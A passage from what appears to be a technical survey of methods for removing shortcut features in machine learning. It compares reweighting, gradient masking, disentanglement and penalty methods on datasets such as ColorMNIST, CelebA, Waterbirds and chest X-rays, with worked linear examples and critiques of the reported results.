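Their ratio tends to the cube root of w, which is about 6.3 for a weight of 256, and stays there however long training continues. More generally, Wang and colleagues proved that for linear models on separable data, the direction of the parameters converges to the unit vector that minimises Σ_i w_i/M_i^α among those that classify every example correctly.

The cube root also affects how large the weights should be. Wang and colleagues analysed two classes, one with τ times as many examples as the other, assuming α = 1 and many more features than examples. They proved a bound on test error for weights close to τ³, because those weights balance the gradients from the two classes. For a 10:1 imbalance, the weight on the rare class would be about 1,000 instead of 10. If the imbalance is severe enough, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least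 one-eighth on balanced test data. Under some of the same conditions, the error of the weighted polynomial loss tends to zero as the dataset and the number of features grow.

Wang and colleagues then trained deep networks well past perfect training accuracy, without regularisation. One dataset had ten cats for every dog, and the other was a 2% sample of CelebA whose smallest group had 33 images. Weighting the examples had little effect with cross-entropy but raised test accuracy with the polynomial loss, to as much as nine points above weighted cross-entropy. Raising the weights to the largest power at which training remained stable, 1.5 on the first dataset and 2 on CelebA, helped further.

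Early stopping improved the results of both losses. With it, the polynomial loss kept a statistically significant advantage on the cats and dogs data, but the two losses were closer on CelebA. Cross-entropy with subsampling also performed competitively. The polynomial loss restores the effect of the weights, but simpler methods such as early stopping and subsampling can achieve much of the same benefit.

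Zhai and colleagues compared the two losses on their six digit images for 10 million epochs. With the logistic loss, the loss became too small for the computer to distinguish from zero, so training stopped before weighted training and ERM had fully converged to the same direction, the limit that the theorem describes. Their normalised parameters were still about 0.06 apart. With the polynomial loss, the distance was above 0.22 and still growing.

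### Why masking escapes the proof

The span proof assumes that every update is a combination of the training inputs. Gradient modulation can break this assumption, even with a single training example.

The example has a shortcut value s = 3, a core value c = 1 and a target of 1. The model is f = a·s + b·c, with the squared loss ½(f − 1)² and both coefficients starting at zero. If the example has weight w, the gradient descent update is

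(a, b) ← (a, b) − η · w · (f − 1) · (3, 1)

Every update points along (3, 1), so the coefficients are always (3k, k) for some k. The output is then 3·3k + k = 10k, which equals the target when k = 0.1. As long as the steps are small enough to converge, training therefore ends at (0.3, 0.1) for any positive weight, and the weight changes only how fast it gets there.

Masking the gradient on the shortcut changes the update direction from (3, 1) to (0, 1). The coefficient a stays at zero and b grows until the output equals the target, so training ends at a = 0, b = 1. The masked and unmasked models both fit the training example exactly, but their outputs differ when the shortcut reverses. On the input (−3, 1), the unmasked model gives 0.3·(−3) + 0.1·1 = −0.8, and the masked model gives 0·(−3) + 1·1 = 1.

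A partial mask can be enough. If it multiplies the shortcut's gradient by m, every update points along (3m, 1), and the output on (−3, 1) is (1 − 9m)/(1 + 9m), which is positive whenever m is below one-ninth. A sensitivity penalty λ·a² also changes the endpoint. Only the solution (0, 1) makes both the loss and the penalty zero, so training reaches it for any positive λ, although very slowly if λ is small.

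Reweighting could reach the same solution only with different data. Suppose the training set also contained the conflicting example (−3, 1), again with a target of 1. The only coefficients that fit both examples are (0, 1), so training would end there for any positive weights. In a model with many noise coordinates, adding the conflicting example might not be enough, because the model could memorise it instead.

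The proof still applies to some methods that edit gradients. GERNE extrapolates between the gradients of two batches, and EDGE subtracts part of a biased gradient from the ordinary one. In a linear model, these gradients are combinations of the training inputs, so the edited update is too. If either method drove the squared loss to zero, it would end at the same parameters as ERM. Spectral decoupling, which penalises the size of the score, also keeps the parameters within the span of the training inputs, and on the single example it would leave the coefficients in the ratio 3 to 1. To avoid this limitation, a method has to treat the shortcut's coordinate differently from the others, which requires information or an assumption about which coordinate that is.

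Masking the wrong coordinate also changes the endpoint, but for the worse. Masking the core feature in the single example leads to the coefficients (1/3, 0), which fit the training data perfectly. On the input (−3, 1), these coefficients give an output of −1, which is further from the target than the −0.8 that ordinary training gives.

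## What each method must be told about the shortcut

A method that treats features differently needs some way to tell the shortcut from the core feature, because masking the shortcut repairs a model while masking the core feature damages it. This need is greatest when the training set has no conflicting examples, for instance when the shortcut s agrees with the label in all 200 examples and the core feature c still agrees in 160.

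Suppose reweighting gives each example a non-negative weight. Let P be the total weighted pull from the 160 examples on which c is right, and Q the total from the 40 on which it is wrong. Each training step raises the shortcut's coefficient a in proportion to P + Q and the core feature's coefficient b in proportion to P − Q. Neither total can be negative, so a is never smaller than b. At best, all 40 examples have a weight of zero, the coefficients stay equal, and the score is zero whenever the features disagree. Otherwise a is larger, and the shortcut determines the prediction when they disagree.

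Masking s still gives 80% accuracy, even if s later reverses.

However, the same two hundred examples would also fit a task where s is the core feature and c is the shortcut. Masking s would then lower accuracy from 100% to 80%, and to 20% if c later reversed. The data are identical in both cases, so whoever chooses the mask has to specify which feature is the shortcut.

### One dataset, two possible core features

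Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that this problem is general. Any distribution of inputs and labels that involves a shortcut could also come from a different process in which at least part of that shortcut is a core feature.

The example has two yes-or-no features and two environments (sources of data, such as two hospitals) that contribute equally. The table shows the percentage of the time each feature agrees with the label under two processes.

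| | First feature, environments 1 and 2 | Second feature, environments 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First feature is core | 75, 75 | 80, 90 |
| Second feature is core | 80, 70 | 85, 85 |

In the merged data from both environments, the first feature agrees with the label 75% of the time and the second 85% of the time, whichever process produced the data. Each combination of features and label also has the same frequency under both processes. A record of each example's environment would identify the core feature, because only that feature is equally reliable in both environments.

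Lin and colleagues tested this on two versions of ColorMNIST. The core feature is digit shape in the usual version and colour in the other. In each test set, the shortcut agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Environment labels | Shape is core | Colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
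| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM given only the core feature | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

Invariant risk minimisation searches for a representation on which a single classifier is best in every environment. It does well whether the shortcut is colour or shape, but only because someone has labelled the environments. EIIL instead estimates the environments from the behaviour of an ordinary network, which is assumed to have learned the shortcut. This works when the shortcut is colour but fails badly when it is shape.

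Environment labels are not the only way to supply the missing information. Lin and colleagues also use variables that often come with the data, such as the time or place of collection. Their method learns to sort examples into environments using such a variable, and chooses the sorting that makes unstable features look as unstable as possible. It measures instability by

λ · Σ_k [R_k(shared classifier) − R_k(classifier k)]

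where R_k is the loss in environment k, and classifier k is fitted to that environment alone. The network then learns a representation that keeps this sum small. The extra variable has to track changes in the shortcut's reliability, so choosing it takes some knowledge of how the data arose.

### SITAR without conflicting examples

SITAR, a method from Pal and colleagues, adds noise to latent factors. It isn't told which factors are the shortcut, so it treats those that correlate most strongly with the label as the shortcut.

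They first checked the rule on ColorMNIST. They trained a β-VAE without labels and varied one latent factor at a time. The factor with the highest correlation changed the digit's colour and largely preserved its shape. On CelebA, the highest-scoring factor mainly changed apparent gender and had little effect on hair colour.

They then varied how often colour matched the label in training, with all of SITAR's settings fixed. The table gives out-of-distribution accuracy in percent.

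| Colour matches the label in training | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.8 | 66.7 | 27.3 | 0.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 56.3 | 53.6 | 61.2 | 0.0 |
| Learning from Failure | 58.5 | 64.3 | 69.6 | 0.0 |
| SITAR | 69.9 | 70.2 | 71.5 | 70.3 |

With no conflicting examples, SITAR scored 70.3% and the other three methods scored zero. The two reweighting methods had no errors to work from, because a network that follows colour makes no training errors when colour always matches the label. A score of exactly zero implies that every test image in this case had the misleading colour. With 10% conflicting examples, Learning from Failure came within two points of SITAR.

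At 50%, colour carries no information, so there is no shortcut to remove. SITAR's in-distribution accuracy was 68.8%, against 74.4% for ERM. The two reweighting methods lost more, scoring 55.3% and 59.8%. Pal and colleagues attribute SITAR's modest loss to the correlations being spread evenly across factors, so that no single factor gets much noise. This suggests that the rule responds partly to how compactly the β-VAE stores a feature. Colour fits in one factor, whereas shape is spread over several, each only weakly correlated with the label.

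The method fails if the factors are not separate. With a small β, the correlation with the label was spread over many factors, and accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as ERM. Once β reached 1, accuracy rose towards the 75% ceiling. Adding equal noise to every factor also did no better than ERM, so the targeting of the noise matters too.

**Photographs.** For CelebA and Waterbirds, Pal and colleagues removed every conflicting example from the training and validation sets. In the main CelebA task, this left 66,874 photographs of men without blond hair and 22,880 of blond women. A second CelebA task used "attractive" as the label and smiling as the shortcut. The test sets contained all four groups. One comparison method, *Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), is designed to confine the shortcut to one part of the representation and discard that part. The table gives worst-group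 accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Method | CelebA, blond | CelebA, attractive | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.5 ± 4.3 | 15.3 ± 1.3 | 23.9 ± 2.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 26.3 ± 0.9 | 20.9 ± 3.1 | 18.8 ± 6.6 |
| Learning from Failure | 25.3 ± 1.7 | 15.5 ± 1.9 | 22.2 ± 3.6 |
| Chroma-VAE | 54.4 | 53.1 | 11.2 ± 2.7 |
| SITAR | 58.9 ± 2.5 | 61.0 ± 1.7 | 31.0 ± 1.8 |

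SITAR roughly doubled ERM's worst-group accuracy on the CelebA hair task and quadrupled it on the other CelebA task. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy of 31.0% was the best score but still below the 50% expected from random guessing. Its average accuracy there was 57.1%, while always answering "landbird" would have scored 78%.

Pal and colleagues attribute the Waterbirds result to the background, which fills most of the image and is hard to isolate in a few factors. Removing the conflicting examples may also make the shortcut harder to separate from the label. In the hair task, this leaves only blond women and non-blond men, so a network that compresses images may store gender and hair colour in the same factor. Adding noise to that factor would then suppress both.

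**Standard training sets.** SITAR roughly tied with Just Train Twice when conflicting examples were restored and a pretrained image network supplied the features. Both scored 81.1% on the worst group in CelebA, and SITAR scored 87.3% against 86.7% on the worst group in Waterbirds. On BAR, the photographs of human actions, SITAR scored 71.7% overall against 68.5%. The figures for the other methods come from their original papers. Pal and colleagues also chose models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so these SITAR results did use group labels.

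The task in the last test, Camelyon17, is to detect tumour tissue in microscope slides. The training slides come from three hospitals and the test slides from two others that use different stains and scanners. SITAR scored 83.3 ± 2.1% on the new hospitals, ERM 81.6 ± 0.6% and Just Train Twice 81.8 ± 2.5%. SITAR's lead over ERM is smaller than the variation in SITAR's scores between runs, so this is weak evidence that the rule works on medical images.

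### Signs that a feature is a shortcut

SITAR uses correlation with the label to identify shortcuts, because a shortcut that displaces the core feature will often be the better predictor in training. But sometimes the core feature predicts better. In the version of ColorMNIST where colour is the core feature, colour's correlation with the label is 0.7 and shape's is 0.5. SITAR's penalty grows with the square of the correlation, so it would be about twice as large for colour as for a single factor that captured shape perfectly. Pal and colleagues did not test this case, but their rule would suppress colour whether it was the shortcut or the core feature.

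Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice instead assume that a network learns the shortcut first because it is the easier feature. Fazla and Hashemi found that difficulty scores mostly track the shortcut, which supports this assumption on common benchmarks, but a core feature can also be easy. When colour was the core feature, Learning from Failure gave extra weight to images in which colour was wrong, and scored six points below ERM.

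**What a small network can learn.** Dagaev and colleagues get their weights from a network too small to learn anything complicated. They argue that a problem that has taken millions of years of evolution and decades of engineering is unlikely to have a trivial solution, so a feature that solves it easily is probably "too good to be true".

They tested this on all 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10. In 30% of each class's training images, they added either a three-pixel line, red for one class and blue for the other, or a faint noise pattern specific to the class. The small network had one convolutional layer with four channels, and its errors determined the sample weights used to train a 56-layer network.

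For the coloured line, a simple classifier using the small network's weights correctly predicted whether an image contained the shortcut 91.5% of the time. With weights from a second large network, the figure was 70.0%, the same as always guessing that the shortcut was absent. When trained with the small network's weights, the large network was about equally accurate whether the added mark was helpful, missing or misleading. Training with weights from a large network gave lower accuracy in all three conditions, and was worse than ordinary training when the mark was helpful or missing.

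No training image in this experiment carried the wrong mark. Reweighting could work anyway because 70% of the images had no mark, and those images supplied most of the weighted gradient. Reweighting therefore needs some examples in which the shortcut is either absent or wrong.

The small network can also learn the core feature. The weights helped less on pairs of classes that were easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships, possibly because the small network had learned something about the animals and ships themselves. In another of Dagaev and colleagues' experiments, even a linear classifier scored 90.8% on ordinary handwritten digits with no colour shortcut. Weighting by its errors would sharply reduce the influence of many images it had classified correctly by shape. Dagaev and colleagues acknowledge that no simple procedure guarantees a network of the right size, and that the choice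 depends on beliefs about the task.

Chroma-VAE assumes that a shortcut is the most compact information that predicts the label. To test this, Yang and colleagues added a small blue patch to CelebA photographs, mostly those of blond people, and trained a network to predict hair colour. They then trained a decoder to reconstruct each photograph from the network's hidden layer. The decoder reproduced the patch sharply and the faces poorly. The narrower the hidden layer, the more the network concentrated on the patch.

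Chroma-VAE uses this tendency in two stages.

1. It trains a variational autoencoder whose latent factors are divided into two parts. Both parts help to reconstruct the image, but only the first feeds a classifier. Training the classifier draws the shortcut into the first part.
2. It discards the first part and trains a new classifier on the second.

On ColorMNIST, a classifier using the first part scored 14.5% out of distribution, and one using the second part scored 72.4%. That result depended on giving the first part only 8 of the 32 factors. When the first part was larger, it also encoded the digit's shape, so discarding that part removed the core feature.

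Yang and colleagues also found that raising β above 1 lowered accuracy, from 72.4% at β = 1 to 70.3% at 5 and 62.8% at 10. They suggest that a β-VAE cannot separate colour from shape because both correlate with the label and therefore with each other. Pal and colleagues mostly used β = 2, where any such effect may be small, but the result gives reason to doubt that a higher β always separates the factors better.

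The method did well on CelebA with no conflicting examples, as the table above shows. On chest X-rays from two collections with very different rates of pneumonia, it reached 57.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with 10.3% for ERM and 52.3% for Just Train Twice. Its average accuracy was 59.9%, compared with 85.0% for ERM, and Yang and colleagues attribute this drop to the autoencoder's difficulty in modelling X-rays. They also expected trouble with backgrounds like those in Waterbirds, which contain too much information to compress into a small part, and the 11.2% in Pal and colleagues' test supports this.

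Pal and colleagues also report that Chroma-VAE loses most of its robustness if the second classifier is a logistic regression or a small neural network. The best ColorMNIST result used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares images by distance. They argue that the second part still contains the shortcut on a smaller scale. The shortcut then barely affects distances, but a classifier with trainable coefficients can amplify it again.

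*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) infers the shortcut from held-out examples of different classes for which a network predicts the same class. If the network calls a landbird on a lake a waterbird, the lake is a likely reason. The method finds a few directions in the last layer's input features that are enough to reproduce the shared prediction. It then refits the last layer to minimise λ·L/L_s, where L is the ordinary loss and L_s is the loss when the layer receives only the part of the features along those directions. A small ratio means the layer predicts well from the full features and badly from the suspected shortcut.

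The method needs informative errors, so using training images on Waterbirds brought almost no improvement because the network already classified most of them correctly. The method could also suppress a core feature, since a landbird shaped like a duck may share real waterbird features with the birds it resembles. On chest X-rays, even random directions gave some benefit, so not all of the method's gains come from finding the shortcut.

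### Labels for other variables

Researchers can record the suspected shortcut instead of guessing it. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, assume that each training example has an auxiliary label v, such as the background of a photograph or the sex of a patient, which is not needed at test time. Their method combines both families of remedies.

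First, it weights each example by

u = P(y) · P(v) / P(y, v)

which makes the label y and the shortcut v independent. When the labels are balanced, this is the importance weight of Do and colleagues, apart from a constant factor. Second, the method penalises any difference between the network's representations of examples with v = 0 and those with v = 1, after weighting. It measures this with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest gap between the two sets in the average value of any function from a chosen class.

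Without the weights, the penalty would also suppress the core feature, because the core feature and the shortcut are correlated in the training data. Uncorrected gradient reversal has the same problem. The weights alone would be enough with unlimited data, but in smaller samples they add noise, which the penalty reduces.

Makar and colleagues tested both parts on chest X-rays, after removing enough healthy women from the training data to make sex a 90% reliable predictor of pneumonia. Each score is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it.

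| Training | Sex predicts pneumonia at test | Sex uninformative at test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The combination did best when the shortcut stopped working and lost almost nothing when it still worked. ERM's low score in the first column is imprecise because its scores had standard errors above 0.06 over five runs.

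A hospital may record dozens of variables without knowing which ones act as shortcuts. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, keep a variable as a shortcut only if it is related to the label once the other variables are fixed, and the image contains information about it once the label and the other variables are fixed. A patient's sugar intake may predict eye disease, but if the image contains no separate information about it, the network cannot use it as a shortcut.

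In a version of Waterbirds with twelve auxiliary labels, only the background and an artificial camera mark affected the image. The tests identified exactly those two in all ten simulations when a network first reduced each image to predictions of the twelve labels, but in only one of ten when run on the raw images. In a second experiment, on diabetic eye disease, the full method scored 0.72 when the shortcut reversed, against 0.69 for ERM. That gain is about as large as the standard error of the method's score, 0.026, although Zheng and Makar say that their method "vastly outperforms" the others there.

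These tests can narrow a list of candidates, but a person has to decide what to record and what to exclude. Makar and colleagues say this choice depends on the problem and ultimately requires judgment. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) also requires someone to name the shortcut and list its possible values. It then has a language model rewrite a text so that the shortcut takes a different value, for instance by changing the names and pronouns in a biography. This can create versions of a text that the training data lack.

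### What the two families need

Gradient modulation sometimes still needs conflicting examples. If the shortcut equals the label throughout training, the two classifiers in gradient reversal have the same targets, so at equal strength their gradients would cancel and the encoder would learn nothing about the label. Makar and colleagues' penalty would have a similar effect, because it would push the two classes' representations together. Zheng and Makar conclude that no learning method can generalise to a missing combination of label and shortcut without strong assumptions or more data. SITAR and Chroma-VAE can train without such combinations because they make strong assumptions.

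| Method | Shortcut labels for training | Examples required | How it identifies the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing groups, Group DRO | All examples | Conflicting | A person names it |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Held-out examples | Conflicting, in the held-out set | A person names it |
| Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure | None | Conflicting | The network learns it first |
| Weights from a small network | None | Shortcut absent or wrong | A small network can learn it |
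| Gradient reversal | All examples | Conflicting | A person names it |
| Penalty along a concept direction | A sample with and without it | Shortcut present in several classes | A person names it |
| Feature sieve | None | No special examples | Early layers can predict the label from it |
| SITAR | None | No special examples | It correlates most with the label |
| Chroma-VAE | None | No special examples | It fits in a small part of the representation |

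The concept-direction penalty has a practical advantage when the shortcut is something like a timestamp or a metal token, because someone can add it to a few images of every class even if it appears in only one class of the original training set. An image's background or a person's sex is much harder to edit without changing anything else.

### Group labels used only for tuning

Many methods that train without shortcut labels still use them to choose settings such as the number of epochs, the strength of a penalty or the weight on suspect examples. Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters by choosing settings first by average accuracy on validation data and then by worst-group accuracy on the same data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent. CVaR DRO trains on a fixed share of the examples, those with the highest current loss.

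| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

When tuned without group labels, all three did worse than an ERM network tuned with group labels, which scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. Tuning on average accuracy usually selected weaker regularisation and longer training, both of which reduce the effect of example weights. Idrissi and colleagues likewise concluded that group labels matter most for choosing a model and much less for training it.

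These labels count as supervision because they provide information that the training data do not. In the two hundred examples, the missing information is a single yes-or-no fact, whether s or c is the core feature. Someone could train one model with s masked and another with c masked, then compare them on a few examples where s conflicts with the label. The model that uses s would get all of them wrong, and the one that uses c would get about 80% right. This comparison uses shortcut labels to choose between the models, even though neither training run used any.

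This also helps explain why so few labels are enough. Just Train Twice kept its full accuracy on Waterbirds when tuned on 119 labelled images, a tenth of the usual validation set. With half as many, its accuracy fell to 76.0%. Labelling 119 images takes far less work than labelling a training set, but someone still has to know that the background is the shortcut, which Liu and colleagues note may be difficult in real applications.

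Zheng and colleagues tune with class labels instead of group labels, choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class. This can hide poor accuracy on a small group within a class, such as blond men in CelebA.

*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) replaces the shortcut labels with the predictions of a deliberately biased classifier. It sorts the validation examples by their true label y and the biased prediction y_b, and averages the accuracy over all K² combinations:

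(1/K²) · Σ (accuracy on examples with label y and biased prediction y_b)

Suppose the validation set looks like the original two hundred examples. If the biased classifier follows s, a model that uses c scores 80% in every combination and so averages 80%. A model that uses s is right exactly when the biased classifier is right, so it averages 50%, and the criterion correctly selects the model that uses c. But if the biased classifier follows c, the model that uses c averages 50% and the model that uses s averages 95%, so the same criterion selects the model that relies on the shortcut.

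## Accuracy and robustness when the methods are compared directly

Most of the scores so far come from papers that introduced a method and compared it with competing methods, using results the researchers had copied or reproduced in their own way. It is fairer to train both kinds of method on the same data, with the same network and the same information about the shortcut. Müller and Berens did this for medical images and also tested combinations of the two.

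### Chest X-rays and retinal scans

In Müller and Berens's chest X-rays, the label is fluid around the lungs and the shortcut is the patient's sex. In their retinal scans, the label is drusen (small deposits beneath the retina) and the shortcut is an artificial filter that removes a narrow band of spatial frequencies. A third dataset contains handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class, 5 to 9 as the other and stroke thickness as the shortcut. They subsampled each training set until the shortcut agreed with the label in 95% of images, while keeping both classes and both shortcut values about equally common.

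Each network was tested on the dataset's own test images, on a balanced set where the shortcut carried no information, and on an inverted set where the shortcut pointed to the wrong label in 95% of images. None of these sets has the 95% correlation found in the training data, so the results do not measure how much accuracy a remedy loses when the shortcut still works.

The score is AUROC, the probability (in percent) that the network ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it. Guessing gives 50. All the methods had access to the shortcut labels. The ERM network compresses each image into four numbers and predicts the disease from two of them (z₁) and the shortcut from the other two (z₂). Rebalancing trains the same network but draws rare combinations of disease and shortcut more often. Gradient reversal uses an undivided representation.

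The table gives AUROC on the inverted sets, with the standard deviation over five training runs. The "readable" columns show how often a nearest-neighbour classifier recovered the shortcut from the part of the representation that predicts the disease. Chance is 50%.

| Method | X-rays, inverted | X-rays, shortcut readable | Retinal scans, inverted | Retinal scans, shortcut readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
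| ERM | 46 ± 4 | 85 | 74 ± 15 | 84 |
| Rebalancing | 84 ± 5 | 67 | 90 ± 9 | 80 |
| Gradient reversal | 64 ± 4 | 69 | 93 ± 5 | 76 |
| Distance-correlation penalty | 49 ± 9 | 76 | 88 ± 5 | 77 |
| Mutual-information penalty | 85 ± 3 | 52 | 97 ± 1 | 53 |
| Rebalancing and gradient reversal | 72 ± 9 | 61 | 92 ± 4 | 65 |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 85 ± 4 | 54 | 98 ± 0 | 55 |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone achieved almost all of the available gain, and gradient reversal achieved less than half of it. On the retinal scans, the two were too close to separate, given the variation between runs. Adding the distance-correlation penalty to rebalancing made no real difference on the X-rays, but it raised the retinal score to 98 and nearly eliminated the variation between runs. Combining the families does not always help, since adding gradient reversal to rebalancing lowered the X-ray score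 from 84 to 72.

How much any method helped also depended on how strongly the shortcut correlated with the label. On the digits, no method gained much over ERM until the shortcut agreed with the label in more than 85% of images. At 98%, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points. On the retinal scans, gradient reversal was competitive at 95% agreement but not at 98%.

### Why the penalty needs balanced data

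Distance correlation measures whether images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂. For a batch of N images, the method computes the distance between every pair in z₁, then centres this table of distances so that every row and column averages zero. Call the result A, and the corresponding table for z₂ B. Then

dCov(z₁, z₂) = √(Σ_ij A_ij · B_ij / N²)

dCor(z₁, z₂) = dCov(z₁, z₂) / √(dCov(z₁, z₁) · dCov(z₂, z₂))

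Training adds λ·dCor to the prediction loss, where dCor is the distance correlation between z₁ and z₂. Distance correlation is zero only when the two are statistically independent, whereas ordinary correlation can miss a curved relationship. The penalty's gradient pushes the encoder to remove from z₁ the information it shares with z₂, which makes this a form of gradient modulation.

Making z₁ and z₂ independent is the wrong goal when the labels are correlated. Suppose z₁ contained exactly the disease label and z₂ exactly the patient's sex. This representation is ideal, but its distance correlation on the 95% training data would be 0.9, so the penalty would push the network away from it. Rebalancing the data would reduce that distance correlation to zero. Makar and colleagues' weights solve this problem for their own penalty, and the same problem would explain why distance correlation scored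 only 49 on the X-rays without rebalancing.

The mutual-information penalty did surprisingly well without rebalancing, given that the same conflict applies to it. It trains an extra network to tell whether z₁ and z₂ come from the same image, and changes the encoder to make this harder.

Müller and Berens also tried maximum mean discrepancy as the penalty, with poor results. On the digits, combining it with rebalancing left the shortcut 98% readable from z₁. They suggest that the penalty is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation, judging from the formula, is that it compares the distribution of z₁ with that of z₂, so it would be zero even if z₂ were an exact copy of z₁.

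That same network scored 97 on the inverted digits, matching rebalancing alone. A network can therefore store the shortcut without relying on it. If z₁ encodes the disease along one axis and the patient's sex along the other, a linear classifier can use only the first axis, while a nearest-neighbour classifier can still recover the sex from distances along the second. Rebalancing seems to work this way on the retinal scans, where it raised AUROC from 74 to 90 but left the shortcut almost as easy to recover from the features as before. This does no harm while the classifier stays fixed, but anyone who later fits a new classifier to those features using correlated data could bring the shortcut back.

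### Example weights and gradient surgery together

*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* tests the two families separately and in combination. Its method, SART, lowers the weight of suspect examples, as described earlier, and also edits their gradients. It looks for two signs of a shortcut. One is low alignment A, the cosine of the angle between the example's gradient g and the average gradient g_V on a validation set. The other is a high share R of the gradient coming from the final answer instead of the reasoning steps. With the chosen settings, the score and weight are

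S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

w = e^(−3S)

An example with A = 0.1 and R = 0.7 has a score of 0.4 and a weight of 0.30. The editing step, which the paper calls gradient surgery, halves the answer's part of the gradient when R exceeds 0.5. When A is below 0.3, it also removes the component along the validation gradient:

g' = g − (g·g_V / ‖g_V‖²) · g_V

The table gives averages over three tasks, in percent. Robustness is accuracy on test examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

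| Training | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8 | 19.4 |
| Reweighting only | 75.2 | 40.1 |
| Gradient surgery only | 73.5 | 40.5 |
| Both | 92.5 | 87.9 |

Each half alone raised robustness by about 21 points, and together they raised it by 68.5. If this result held up elsewhere, it would strongly support combining sample reweighting with gradient modulation, but there are several reasons for caution.

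**The tasks are tiny and synthetic.** The model has 3.2 million parameters and trains on 2,000 examples per task. In one task it must decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is whether the first number is at least 5. The shortcut rule determines the labels of 70% of the training examples, and the true rule determines the other 30%, so most training labels are wrong where the rules disagree. A model that could compute both rules would still follow the shortcut in those cases unless the examples labelled by the true rule were weighted more than 2.3 times as heavily as the others. Just Train Twice should be able to find these examples, yet it scored 19.0%, slightly below ordinary training. The researchers may not have tuned the competing methods well.

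SART guides training with the gradient from the 500 validation examples, all of which follow the true rule. Only about 600 training examples are labelled by the true rule, so the validation set nearly doubles the number of reliable labels. None of the eleven competing methods trains directly on the validation examples. Refitting the last layer on them, as in Deep Feature Reweighting, would have been a natural comparison.

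**The projection also removes helpful components.** Suppose the validation gradient is (1, 0) and an example's gradient is (0.2, 0.98). The alignment is 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the projection leaves (0, 0.98) and deletes the component that would have lowered the validation loss. The deletion helps only when the alignment is negative. The paper reports that gradients from shortcut examples tend to be negatively aligned, but those from the other examples cluster around zero. The projection must therefore also affect many of the other examples, and about half of those affected lose a helpful component.

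**The scores are unstable.** In a separate analysis of the settings, the same configuration reached 74.2% robustness instead of 87.9%. Projecting out 50%, 80% and 100% of the component gave robustness of 70.2%, 56.4% and 74.2%. This erratic pattern could be due to variation between runs, but the paper gives no error bars for these figures.

### Group weights with a penalty on the representation

A combination tested on standard datasets gave smaller but more credible gains. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) added a penalty to Group DRO. Their method, SCER, averages the network's internal representation over each group. The difference between the averages for two backgrounds of the same class gives a direction for the shortcut, and the difference between the averages for two classes on the same background gives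 a direction for the core feature. The penalty increases as the final layer relies more on the shortcut direction and decreases as it relies more on the core direction.

The motivation is a formula for worst-group error. Let S be the number of standard deviations by which the classifier's score moves when only the shortcut changes, and C the number by which it moves when only the class changes. If the representations in each group follow bell curves with the same spread, and training contains almost no conflicting examples, the error in the worst group is

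Φ((S − C) / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With S = 2 and C = 1, the error is 69%. Reducing S to zero lowers it to 31%.

The penalty does not exactly match this formula because, as printed, it takes the absolute value of each coordinate of the difference. A shortcut direction of (1, −1) therefore becomes (1, 1). A classifier with weights (1, −1) relies entirely on that shortcut, but its weights are perpendicular to (1, 1), so its penalty would be zero. This makes the experiments better evidence for the method than the theorem.

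On ColorMNIST with 95% correlation, the penalty raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 72.8%. The increase was from 38.7% to 56.0% with 99% correlation. The most informative test removed one of the four groups from training. SCER scored 59.6% on its worst group, Group DRO 44.1%, balanced sampling 16.3% and balanced weighting 10.0%. Reweighting cannot compensate for a group with no examples. However, the other class still appeared in both colours, so the data still contained information about the direction in which colour changes the representation, and a penalty can apply that direction to both classes.

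### Several shortcuts at once

Each experiment above deals with one known shortcut. An older paper by Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, covers a harder case. It compares seven methods, using the same network for all methods on a given dataset. The researchers built one dataset, Biased MNIST, in which each image is a grid containing one target digit. Seven other properties, such as the background colour and the shapes in the other cells, each match the digit in 70% of training images. They also used GQA-OOD, a set of questions about photographs that separates common answers from rare ones.

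The table shows six rows from their results. For CelebA and Biased MNIST, the score is accuracy averaged equally over the groups. For GQA-OOD, it is the average of the accuracies on common and rare answers. On Biased MNIST, methods that need shortcut labels received labels for one of seven properties at a time, and their scores are averages over the seven. On GQA-OOD, the averages are over four ways of defining the groups.

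| Method | Needs shortcut labels to train | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 80.3 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
| Group weighting | Yes | 87.4 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.5 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
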